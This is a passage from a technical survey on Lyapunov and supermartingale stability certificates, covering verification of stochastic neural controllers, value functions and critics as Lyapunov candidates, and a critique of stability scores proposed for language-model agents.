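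For example, let x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + w, with w uniform between −1 and 1, and let V = |x|. From x = 2, the next state lies between 0 and 2, and the expected value of V is 1. We can bound this expected value from above by dividing the range of w into equal cells and averaging the largest V in each. One cell gives a bound of 2, which shows no decrease. Two cells give (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and ten give 1.1.

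The verifier can do this calculation only at finitely many states, so it uses a grid and adds a margin for the states in between. In the example, moving x by at most 0.1 changes the expected next value of V by at most 0.05 and V itself by at most 0.1. The expected decrease at a grid point must therefore exceed 0.15. At x = 2, the two-cell bound shows a decrease of 0.5, which proves that V falls in expectation from every state within 0.1 of 2. For a neural controller, the margin is the grid spacing times

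K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for V, the dynamics and the controller.

High probabilities make this margin a serious problem. A reach-avoid proof with p = 99.9999% needs V to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe ones. Such a steep V has a huge Lipschitz constant and needs an extremely fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. The verifier then checks that

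log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where V now stands for the network's output. The function 1.5ˣ for the random walk shows the advantage: its logarithm is a straight line with slope 0.41. Badings and colleagues also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants, which allow a coarser grid.

These are the main results for discrete time:

| System | State variables | Certified probability | Time | Source |
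|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with noise | 2 | 100%, reaching the target only | 9 minutes | Lechner and colleagues |
| Pendulum with noise | 2 | 100%, reaching the target only | 3 minutes | Lechner and colleagues |
| Linear system with noise | 2 | 93.3% | Up to 3 hours | Žikelić and colleagues |
| Pendulum with noise | 2 | 92.1% | Up to 3 hours | Žikelić and colleagues |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | Up to 3 hours | Žikelić and colleagues |
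| The same three systems | 2 | 99.9999% | 1 to 2 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 7 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
| Four-variable test system | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | Up to 90 minutes | Badings and colleagues |

The certified probabilities are lower bounds, so the increase between 2022 and 2024 could come from a better proof rather than a safer pendulum.

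Verifiers have handled only a few variables in random systems, fewer than the ten they have reached in deterministic ones. For a random system, the verifier must divide the noise into cells as well as the states into a grid, and the number of cells grows with the number of noise variables.

Certification can also require changing the controller. Žikelić and colleagues tried to certify three briefly trained controllers as they were, but failed every time. When they let training adjust the controller along with V, they certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

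### Continuous time, longer tasks and changed systems

In continuous time, noise adds a term to the expected rate of change of V that depends on V's curvature. For a system that drifts towards zero at the rate −x under steady noise of strength g, the expected rate of change of V = x² is −2x² + g². This is negative only when |x| is above g/√2, so we can use V to prove that the system returns to a region around zero, but not that it settles at zero.

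Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) certify reach-avoid behaviour for random systems in *Training with Hard Constraints*. Certified training, in which a loss of zero proves that the certificate's conditions hold, worked for systems with up to five variables. For systems with ten, they trained on samples instead and guaranteed, with high confidence, that the conditions hold for all but a small set of states.

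*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) addresses the scaling problem by letting the certificate change with time, because a fixed one may need a very large network. It constructs the certificate without having to verify a neural network.

Certificates can also cover tasks that never end, such as answering every request, however many arrive. Reaching a target once is not enough for such a task, so V has to be able to rise again for the next request. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a *Streett supermartingale* for this purpose. V must fall by at least ε in expectation while a request is waiting, and must not rise in expectation when no request is waiting or being answered, but it can jump to any finite value when the system answers a request. The probability that a request waits forever is zero,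 because V would eventually have to fall below zero, and it cannot be negative.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses the converse question of whether a suitable certificate exists whenever the system satisfies the task. According to Abate and colleagues, it gives complete certificates for systems with countably many states. They note that no method had yet trained neural certificates for this whole class of tasks.

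All these proofs assume that the model describes the real system, including its noise. *VeRecycle* (2025) looks for guarantees that can be recovered from an old certificate after the system changes. Giacobbe and colleagues instead monitor the certificate while the system runs. A single rise in V is not evidence of a violation, so their monitor accumulates evidence by betting on changes in V.

For the robot on flat ground, one possible bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the rate assumed in the certificate, the expected factor is 1, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, which is where the monitor raises an alarm. If the robot starts slipping half the time, the wealth typically grows by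 nearly 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so a monitor can still miss violations. In the building benchmark with an 8% heating loss, a monitor that gave more weight to past observations from nearby states detected the violation in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. A monitor that weighted all past observations equally never detected it. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened another system's controller by 5%, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but each of their three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs.

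## Can a reward, value function or learned critic be a Lyapunov function?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize total reward or, equivalently, minimize total cost, where cost is negative reward. Many of its algorithms also train a second network, called the critic, to estimate the value function, which is the total future cost from each state under the policy. A good critic's estimate should be low near the goal and high far from it, so the critic is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function, and it needs no separate training.

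The immediate cost is usually a worse candidate than the value function, because a good policy often has to raise the cost now to lower it later. Suppose a cart's cost is its position squared plus its velocity squared. At rest 1 metre from the target, the cart has a cost of 1. To return, it must first pick up speed, and if it reaches a velocity of −0.1 before its position has noticeably changed, the cost rises to 1.01. The value function avoids this problem by also counting future costs.

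### Total cost without discounting

Let c(x) be a cost that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and let f be the dynamics with the policy included. The total cost from x is

V(x) = c(x(0)) + c(x(1)) + c(x(2)) + …, with x(0) = x.

Separating the first term gives V(x) = c(x) + V(f(x)), so

V(f(x)) − V(x) = −c(x).

V falls at each step by exactly the cost c(x). It is also at least c(x), so it is positive away from the target. For example, if f(x) = x/2 and c(x) = x², then V(x) = (4/3)x², and one step lowers it to (1/3)x².

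V must also be finite and continuous. Assuming that V is finite assumes most of what we wanted to prove, because if the cost increases with distance from the target, the total can be finite only if the distance tends to zero. Continuity rules out a system that always arrives at the target but sometimes makes a large excursion first, even from starting states very close to it. Those excursions add to V, so V would not shrink to zero near the target.

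### What discounting changes

Most reinforcement learning multiplies the cost t steps ahead by gᵗ, for some discount factor g below 1. The value function then satisfies V(x) = c(x) + gV(f(x)), which gives

V(f(x)) − V(x) = ((1 − g)V(x) − c(x)) / g.

V therefore falls only where the present cost c(x) is greater than (1 − g)V(x). This is a weighted average of the present and all future costs, because the weights (1 − g)gᵗ add up to 1, so V rises when future costs are higher on average than the present cost. With g = 0.9 and c = 1, V falls from 8 to about 7.8 in one step, but rises from 12 to about 12.2.

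A discounted V can be finite even if the system diverges. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, studied the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with cost x² + u², where u is the control. Solving for the optimal policy at different discount factors gives:

| g | V(x) | Next state | Change in V per step |
|---|---|---|---|
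| 0.2 | 2.24x² | 1.38x | +91% |
| 1/3 | 3x² | x | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.56x² | 0.72x | −48% |
| 0.9 | 4.16x² | 0.42x | −82% |
| 1 | 4.24x² | 0.38x | −85% |

At g = 0.2 the policy is exactly optimal, yet the state grows by 38% per step. The cost nearly doubles at each step, but its weight falls to a fifth of its previous value, so the total stays finite. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) explains that for linear systems with quadratic costs, V is a Lyapunov function for a different system, in which every next state is multiplied by √g. Here that system multiplies x by 0.62 per step and is stable, but this doesn't imply that the real system is stable.

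Increasing g can make the optimal policy unstable. In an example with two state variables, de Brusse and colleagues found that the optimal policy is stable for g below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. The system is stable without any control, so at the intermediate values the optimal policy itself destabilises it.

### Sufficient conditions

The formula for the change in V implies that V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step if V(x) ≤ C·c(x) at every state, where c(x) is the present cost and C is a constant below 1/(1 − g). This limit on C is 10 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99.

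Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, show how to apply this test to an optimal policy without calculating V. Suppose that from every state some sequence of actions keeps the cost after k steps below Kσᵏ times the lowest possible immediate cost, with σ < 1. The optimal policy can do no worse in total, so the test succeeds if

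g > (K − 1)/(K − σ).

With K = 4 and σ = 0.5, g must be above 0.86. If the costs can shrink by only 1% per step (σ = 0.99), g must be above 0.997.

The test can be far too strict. For a linear system with two state variables, Gaitsgory and colleagues found that V passes it only when g is above about 0.846, although V is a Lyapunov function for g down to about 0.334. The optimal policy remains stable down to about 0.311. When g is between about 0.311 and 0.334, V rises from some states even though the system converges.

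A cost that is zero at some states away from the target, such as one that depends only on a cart's position, needs a different argument. As Gaitsgory and colleagues restate them, the conditions of Postoyan and colleagues require that

- the cost is never negative,
- the optimal V is at most α₂(‖x‖) for every discount factor, where α₂ is increasing and zero at zero,
- some function W ≥ 0, small near the target, changes by at most −α_W(‖x‖) + χ(c) at every step, whatever the action, where α_W and χ are increasing, unbounded and zero at zero.

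The third condition is a form of detectability in which the cost takes the place of the sensor outputs used earlier. It ensures that the system cannot stay far from its target while the cost is zero.

The candidate is now V + W. In the simplest case, χ(c) = c, and the changes in V and W add up to at most

((1 − g)/g) · V(x) − α_W(‖x‖).

The first term shrinks to zero as g approaches 1. So for any outer radius Δ and inner radius δ, some g makes the sum negative at every distance between δ and Δ. The system then moves from any starting state in a large region to a small neighbourhood of the target, but not necessarily to the target itself. Postoyan and colleagues call this semiglobal practical stability. They also prove stronger results under stronger assumptions. For example, if V and α_W are both quadratic, a single g works at every distance.

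*Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for recurrence in random systems. A system is recurrent if it keeps returning to a region around the target.

### From the value function to a learned critic

These results concern the exact value function, which a critic V̂ only approximates. If the error is at most e at every state, V̂ could be e too low at the current state and e too high at the next one, so its change can differ from the true change by up to 2e. Only true decreases larger than 2e are certain to appear as decreases in V̂.

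In the example with g = 0.9, c = 1 and V = 8, the true decrease is 0.22, so e must be below 0.11, or 1.4% of V. With g = 0.99 and V = 80, the decrease is 0.20, so e must be below 0.13% of V. A discount factor close to 1 makes the exact value function a better Lyapunov candidate, but the critic must then approximate it with a smaller relative error.

The true decrease tends to zero near the target, so no fixed error is small enough there. Without discounting, V falls by c(x), and the argument covers only states where c(x) is above 2e. Similarly, *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) shows that an approximately optimal policy may bring the state only to a neighbourhood of the target.

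In practice, nobody knows e. Training makes a critic accurate on average over the states the policy visits, which does not bound its error at every state. The critic may also have been trained on a different policy from the one in use, because many algorithms train a policy that samples its actions and then deploy only its most likely action.

If the dynamics are known, though, the critic doesn't have to be accurate. A critic that is twice the true value everywhere has an error of 100%, but it decreases at exactly the same states as the true value function. A verifier can check whether V̂(f(x)) is below V̂(x), as it would for any other candidate, without using the true value function.

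### Correcting a critic

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, start from a trained policy and its critic J, and train another network φ to correct the critic. Their candidate is

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²,

with β = 0.01 and the target at 0. Like the formula that Yang and colleagues use, this one makes V zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

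They also replace the usual decrease condition with a multi-step one that lets V rise temporarily:

(1/M) · [w₁V(x(t+1)) + … + w_M V(x(t+M))] < V(x(t)).

The weights wᵢ are non-negative and average at least 1, so at least one of the next M values must be below the current one. A third network outputs the weights, which may depend on the current state, and training penalises violations at sampled states. In the experiments, the weighted average had to be at least 2% below V(x(t)).

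To motivate the multi-step condition, Long and colleagues return to the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t). Adding a quadratic term to V and testing for a one-step decrease proves stability only for g above 0.809. Their two-step test lowers this to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it close to the true threshold of 1/3. The gap comes from the test rather than the value function, since V by itself falls at every step whenever g is above 1/3, as the table above shows.

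They then tried the method on two simulated tasks in which a policy has to swing a pole upright and keep it there:

| Task | Policies | M | Excluded radius | Test states | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 0.05 | 10,000 | None |
| Cart and pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | None |

PPO, SAC and TD-MPC are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. PPO is missing from the second row because its policy failed to stabilise the cart and pole from some starting states. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth. These tests sampled the full state space, whereas earlier work verified only a region around the upright position.

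Long and colleagues describe these policies as certified, but their evidence comes from a sample of test states. If those states were drawn independently, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate outside the excluded ball is below about 0.03% for the pendulum and 0.0003% for the cart-pole.

The paper does contain formal proofs, for controllers trained together with a new V instead of for existing policies. Here the weights are fixed and the verifier α,β-CROWN checks the multi-step condition. Allowing more steps enlarged the certified region, whose volume they estimated by sampling:

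| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path-following vehicle | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The proofs took longer because the verifier has to bound several future states instead of one. As with other multi-step conditions, the certified region need not be invariant, so the proof shows that trajectories converge but not that they stay inside the region. None of these formally verified functions contains a critic. Long and colleagues list formally verifying reinforcement-learning policies with learned weights and certificates as an open problem.

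### Lyapunov conditions as a training signal or prompt

Lyapunov conditions can also guide a policy even if no one has proved that they hold. Dawson and colleagues describe methods that train a controller to satisfy the conditions, sometimes with no other reward. They also describe a filter that changes each proposed action as little as possible while making V fall. The filter guarantees convergence only if V is valid, which requires, among other things, that every state have an action that lowers V. If V is unverified, the system may reach a state where no action lowers it.

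*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a Lyapunov-like condition to choose prompts for a transformer agent trained on recorded behaviour. At test time, the agent uses a learned world model, which predicts the next state, to simulate several trajectories from its starting state. It keeps segments that satisfy the condition and adds them to its context as examples to follow, without changing its weights. On two sets of simulated tasks, this reduced costs and failures by up to a factor of two, with equal or better reward.

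The condition uses an energy E(s, a) = −log ρ(s, a), where ρ estimates how often the agent takes action a in state s, so rare state-action pairs have high energy. The score G(s, a) is the highest energy on the best available path minus the current energy. Han and colleagues check at each step whether G is positive and has not risen.

According to the theorem, the optimisation that defines G is equivalent, up to a constant, to choosing the imagined trajectory most likely to pass both checks, on average over its steps. This justifies ranking trajectories this way, but it does not establish that the best one passes at every step, that the real environment behaves like the world model, or that a falling G brings the agent closer to a target. For example, suppose the only available path has energies 1, 2 and 3. By the printed definition, G is then 2, 1 and 0, so it falls steadily while the agent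 moves into less familiar states.

The paper's argument that the agent can't leave a safe set also has a gap, and discounting is the cause. It relies on an earlier model that requires

G(s, a) ≥ g · E[lowest G available at the next state],

where E[·] is an expected value. Han and colleagues conclude that G cannot increase if the agent always picks the action with the lowest G. But the inequality allows the expected value of G to rise by a factor of 1/g. With g = 0.99 that is 1% per step, or a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps.

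### Reward-shaping potentials

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to give a learning agent extra rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method takes any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds gΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step, where g is the discount factor. In the discounted total, each Φ term cancels against the next, leaving only −Φ at the starting state. Every policy gets the same bonus from that state, so their ranking doesn't change. A good Φ speeds up learning by rewarding progress, but the theorem also holds for a Φ that is random or that rewards moving away from the goal. Φ therefore doesn't have to decrease, or even change consistently, along any trajectory. An optimal policy that is unstable without the extra rewards remains optimal and unstable with them, so the theorem doesn't establish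 stability.

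## Do the stability scores proposed for language-model agents meet the conditions?

Most stability scores proposed for language-model agents come without a proof that they decrease. The proofs that exist either assume the decrease or concern something much simpler than the agent. Many of the papers proposing these scores don't claim more than that, and several state their limits plainly.

Four questions help to sort the proposals: what the state is, what the target set is, whether the dynamics are known, and for which states a decrease has been proved. Even the state is awkward to define for an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines it as the full context window plus any persistent memory. The harness, the program around the model, determines how much of this the model receives at each call. If the agent can edit files or send messages, the state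 also includes the things it acts on. A score computed from recent replies therefore measures only part of the state, and it can look fine while the rest gets worse.

### Scores that measure consistency

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines twelve measures of behaviour into an Agent Stability Index (ASI). They include the similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, the order of tool calls and the share of interactions that a human has to correct. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, and the first 20 interactions of a workflow set the baseline. Averaging the measures in groups of three gives

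ASI = 0.30 · responses + 0.25 · tool use + 0.25 · coordination + 0.20 · boundaries.

The index covers a moving window of 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Rath presents the ASI as a monitoring metric, not as a Lyapunov function. The natural candidate would be 1 − ASI, which is zero when behaviour is perfectly stable. But the target would be the agent's initial behaviour, good or bad. An agent that makes the same mistake throughout can score highly on most of the twelve measures.

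A weighted sum can also hide a collapse. If all three tool-use measures drop to 0 and everything else stays perfect, the ASI is exactly 0.75, which is not low enough for an alarm. If only the human-correction measure drops to 0, the ASI is still 0.93.

In Rath's simulations, 1 − ASI moves in the wrong direction, rising over 200 interactions from 0.06 to 0.33 without countermeasures and from 0.06 to 0.11 with all three that Rath proposes. Rath states that the workflows, 847 of them in the main analysis, are simulated. The numbers therefore reflect the rules of the simulation, and we can't use them to estimate how fast real agents drift.

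The "ethical entropy" of Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, has a similar problem with its target. A classifier sorts a model's responses to a prompt into five classes: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, appropriate refusal, inappropriate refusal, and off-topic. If pᵢ is the share of responses in class i, the entropy is

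S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅).

S measures how evenly the responses are spread over the classes, but Fadli treats it as a state variable that measures how far a model has diverged from human goals. If every response is misaligned, S is 0, the same as for a perfect model and lower than the average of 0.12 that Fadli reports for instruction-tuned models. On a borderline prompt, a model that gives a good answer half the time and an appropriate refusal the other half has S = ln 2, or 0.69, about the same as the average of 0.70 for the less aligned "base" models.

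The alert rule is also unreliable, because one unusual response can trigger it and slow drift can go undetected. The rule is meant to catch entropy that rises by more than 0.001 per step. The printed algorithm samples 50 responses to each new prompt and raises an alert if S differs from its value on the previous prompt by more than 0.001. If all 50 responses to one prompt fall in the same class, and 49 of 50 do on the next, S jumps from 0 to 0.098, nearly 100 times the threshold. In Fadli's chatbot case study, S rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions, an average of only 0.0007 per interaction, which is below the threshold.

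Fadli also assumes that entropy rises at a constant rate in the base models, which the study followed for 1,000 simulated steps. The reported rate of about 0.013 per step couldn't last that long, because the entropy of five classes is at most ln 5, or about 1.61, and would reach that limit within 124 steps. Fadli's listed limitations include the simulated environments, the classifier's errors and behaviours that the five classes may miss, such as strategic deception.

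*MAXS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solves maths and science problems with a search tool and a code tool, simulating four steps ahead before choosing the next one. Each simulated step has a log-probability g under the model. The paper calls a low variance of these log-probabilities "Lyapunov-like" and supports this by showing that if the variance of N values is at most ε, every value is within √(Nε) of the mean.

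The bound is correct, but it holds for any list of numbers, because one squared deviation can't exceed the sum of all the squared deviations. It doesn't involve any dynamics or target. If the log-probabilities are −1, −1, −1 and −1, the variance is 0, even if the model is repeating the same wrong step. If they are −4, −3, −2 and −1, the variance is 1.25, although the model is becoming more confident at each step.

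The variance seems to help as one part of a score for choosing steps. Removing it lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks from 63.5% to 61.4% with one small model, and from 42.9% to 37.7% with another.

### A decrease that follows from an assumption

AOI, short for AI-Oriented Operations, is a system of three agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer infrastructure. A language model repeatedly compresses the logs and results that the agents share. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AOI*, give a Lyapunov theorem for this compression. Let D be the distance between the current context and a context C* that compression leaves unchanged. They assume that C* exists and that one round of compression gives

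next D ≤ αD + ε, with α < 1,

where ε is the language model's error. Repeating the inequality gives D ≤ αᵗD(0) + ε(1 + α + α² + …), so D ends up at or below ε/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.2. The function V = D²/2 falls whenever D is above this level.

The algebra is correct, and Bai and colleagues state their assumptions openly. But they assume an inequality that already contains the decrease, so the theorem can't be evidence that a real compressor is stable. They say α depends on how much neighbouring windows of text overlap. They assume that an overlap above 50% keeps α below 1, but their own compressor uses an overlap of exactly 50%.

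This kind of stability is also of doubtful value. The theorem is about applying compression repeatedly to its own output, while the real system keeps adding new logs. And if every context moves towards the same C*, the contexts of two different incidents end up within 2ε/(1 − α) of each other, although a memory for diagnosis has to keep a database failure distinguishable from a misconfigured network. A compressor that replaced every context with the same blank summary would satisfy the assumption with ε = 0.

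The paper's theorem about task scheduling has the same structure. Its potential is a weighted sum over the queued tasks, and it derives convergence from an assumed inequality on the potential's expected change. The experiments give a good reason to use the compressor whether or not it contracts. In simulated incidents, the full system resolved 94.2% of tasks, compared with 88.5% without the compressor.

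Observed convergence can't replace the missing proof either. Shigemura (2025), in *Recursive Knowledge Synthesis for Multi-LLM Systems*, treats convergence in about 89% of trials as evidence that a loop of three models is a contraction. But a contraction converges from every starting point, so the remaining trials are evidence against this if they really failed to converge.

### Measuring how the agent moves

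*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a better definition of the state, as all the information that the agent retains from one step to the next. It then estimates the dynamics by sampling. In one task, the state is a word whose letters, numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26, add up to 100, and the model must reply with another such word. In a second task, the state is a formula that the agent revises to fit data.

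They look for a potential V such that, for any two states f and g,

ln [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g),

where P is the probability of a transition and V absorbs a scaling constant. Physicists call this condition detailed balance. If the model is five times as likely to go from f to g as to go back, then V is higher at f by ln 5, or 1.61. In the formula task, the two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.92.

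Song and colleagues say V would be a Lyapunov function if and only if no possible transition raised it. Of the 9,769 transitions they report with an estimated probability above 5%, V fell in 69.56%, stayed the same in 4.62% and rose in 25.83%, giving 2,523 counterexamples to that condition.

Detailed balance itself causes the conflict, so better data would not remove it. The equation requires each transition to be possible in reverse, so if V falls when the agent moves from f to g, it rises by the same amount when the agent moves back. In the word task, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash went back and forth between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". The paper's main finding, its evidence for detailed balance, therefore counts against V as a Lyapunov function in the deterministic sense.

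V might still meet the Foster–Lyapunov condition, but pooled percentages can't show whether it does. The data are also sparse, since only 2,551 of the 7,484 formulas in the database have more than one sampled transition.

Even a V that passed this test might lead the agent to a poor result. Song and colleagues point out that low-potential formulas, which the models tend to generate, don't necessarily fit the data better.

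Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studied even simpler loops, in which the model's only input besides a fixed instruction is its last sentence. The sentence is then the whole state. An embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, makes it possible to measure the similarity between sentences. Both loops started from the same sentence about music and ran for 50 steps:

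| | "Make it more fluent" | "Summarise, then negate" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters found | 1, 2 or 5, depending on the settings | None |

Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the centre of each cluster an attractor. However, Tacheny does not claim that the embedding is the true state, assume a bound on how the model transforms text, or guarantee anything beyond the steps observed.

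Showing a contraction in the usual mathematical sense would require running at least two starting sentences to see whether they move closer together. A perfect paraphraser would fail that test because, by preserving meaning, it would keep a sentence about music far from a sentence about taxes. The paraphrase loop may well be stable in the weak sense without converging to any target chosen in advance. The "attractor" is an average that Tacheny's program calculates from the run itself.

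### A proof for equations that stand in for models

Of all these proposals, the most complete Lyapunov analysis is by Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*. It concerns several models that keep adapting and influence one another, as might happen inside a bank. The state of model k is a list of numbers Wₖ, which changes at the rate

−αWₖ + γ · Σⱼ Aₖⱼ(Φ − Wⱼ) + noise.

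Here α is the strength of each model's pull towards zero, γ is the coupling strength, Aₖⱼ is the weight of model j's influence on model k, and Φ is a shared reference point. The candidate V is half the sum of the squared entries.

Nagaraj shows that the system is stable if γ is below α/|λ|, where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of A. Two models with one number each, Φ = 0 and no noise make the reason visible. The equations are then

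Ẇ₁ = −αW₁ − γW₂, Ẇ₂ = −αW₂ − γW₁.

Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that W₁ + W₂ shrinks at the rate α + γ, but W₁ − W₂ shrinks only at the rate α − γ, so the models move apart if γ is above α. This can happen even though each model would be stable alone, which is why Nagaraj argues for checking them jointly.

For five models with α = 0.1, the limit on γ is 0.40 if each influences all the others equally, 0.124 if they form a ring, and 0.10 if they all connect through one hub. For the hub, this particular V proves stability only up to 0.08, although the system is also stable between 0.08 and 0.10. When γ is below the limit that V can prove, V falls in expectation from every state where it is large enough, but noise keeps it from settling at zero.

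The conditions therefore hold for the stated equations, in the form suited to random systems. This does not show that the equations describe a real model, as Nagaraj acknowledges. Wₖ is an "effective coordinate", such as the parameters of a small add-on network or a summary statistic, and not the full set of weights. If it were the full set, reaching the target W = 0 would set every weight to zero and destroy the model. The equations also omit the gradient of the actual task, and the numerical studies simulate the equations rather than test a trained network.

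The sign of the coupling also needs checking against how real models affect each other. Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull towards a weighted average of Φ and the other models' weights, but in the equation a rise in Wⱼ pushes Wₖ down. If the two models in the example pulled towards each other instead, with a coupling of γ(W₂ − W₁) on the first and γ(W₁ − W₂) on the second, their difference would shrink at the rate α + 2γ, and no amount of coupling would make them unstable.

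The paper also explains why an obvious way to monitor such a system is useless. One could ask a firm to prove at regular intervals that V's expected rate of change, at the current weights, is below −αV + β, where β is the contribution of the noise. Without coupling, the expected rate is exactly −2αV + β, so the check reduces to αV > 0. Every non-zero state passes, and the margin grows with V, so a system whose weights had blown up would pass by a wide margin.

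Nagaraj therefore has the firm prove, once per configuration, that its declared α, γ and A satisfy the stability condition. The firm can do this without revealing A by using a zero-knowledge proof, but the proof does not show that the declared values describe the firm's models.

Another option is to restrict the agent enough to make a proof possible. In *Stable Agentic Control* (2026), language models that defend a computer network can choose only from finite catalogues of actions, and deterministic tools do the calculations. The proof checker Lean 4 has verified the system's composite Lyapunov function.

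### Semantic early stopping

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studies a loop in which one model, the Writer, drafts an answer and another, the Critic, suggests changes. An earlier version of the project claimed that a round of revision is a Banach contraction, a map that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying such a map repeatedly leads to its only fixed point from any starting point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved such a factor for language models, and because the same call can return different text. The new version proves that the loop stops and relies on measurements for everything else.

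**The proof.** The loop stops for any of four reasons:

- the Critic approves the draft,
- the last two changes in meaning were both small,
- a quality score has stopped rising,
- the loop has reached its round limit, which is six in the experiments.

The round number goes up by one each time and no setting can switch off the limit, so the loop halts within six rounds, even if an adversary writes the drafts.

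A limit on the number of rounds gives a simple Lyapunov argument. Let V be the number of rounds left. V is positive until the limit stops the loop, when it reaches zero, and it falls by one each round regardless of the text generated. The proof is short because it depends only on a counter with known dynamics. It shows that the counted loop ends, but not that the answer is good or that any other loop ends. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), an agent can run forever if no effective limit, such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout or a budget, covers the whole feedback path.

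**The distances.** To measure changes in meaning, Shrivastava embeds each draft and takes one minus the cosine similarity to the previous draft. A change counts as small if this distance is below 0.06. On one question, whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the drafts went as follows:

| Round | Words | Distance from previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
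| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The stopping rule ends the loop at round 4, after two small changes in a row. The score had just fallen from 0.64 to 0.62, but it reached 0.66 in the later rounds that the rule leaves out.

The main test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages. A small language model with 8 billion parameters was used for both roles and to judge quality. Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each question once and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences between the rules' results can't come from differences in the text.

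The distances fell by about 0.009 per round on average, and the downward tendency was statistically significant (p = 0.0013). But the distance fell at every round in only about 5% of the trajectories, or roughly three of the 60, compared with about 0.8% expected if the five distances in each trajectory came in random order. The decrease condition therefore fails on nearly every question.

A distance that fell every time would not prove convergence either, because it measures how far the draft has just moved, not how far it still has to go. For example, a point could move around a circle by 1 radian, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. The moves keep shrinking and tend to zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the point keeps going round forever.

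**Cost and quality.** The quality score combines four ratings by the judge and runs from 0 to 1. Running all six rounds gave an average of 0.670. The other rules compare with that as follows:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small changes in a row | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four rules together | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
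| Always the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| The best-scoring draft, in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping after two small changes saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality (p = 0.81). The judge's scores were too noisy to show that any loss was below 0.02. Using all four rules used more than twice as many tokens as running every round, because the judge had to score each draft. The Critic's approval on its own never ended a loop early.

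A fixed limit of three rounds saved more computation than the semantic rule at about the same quality. Stopping after the first draft used the least computation and had the highest average score of any practical rule, although its lead over the sixth draft could be chance (p = 0.17). The drafts settled down over the six rounds but didn't get measurably better.

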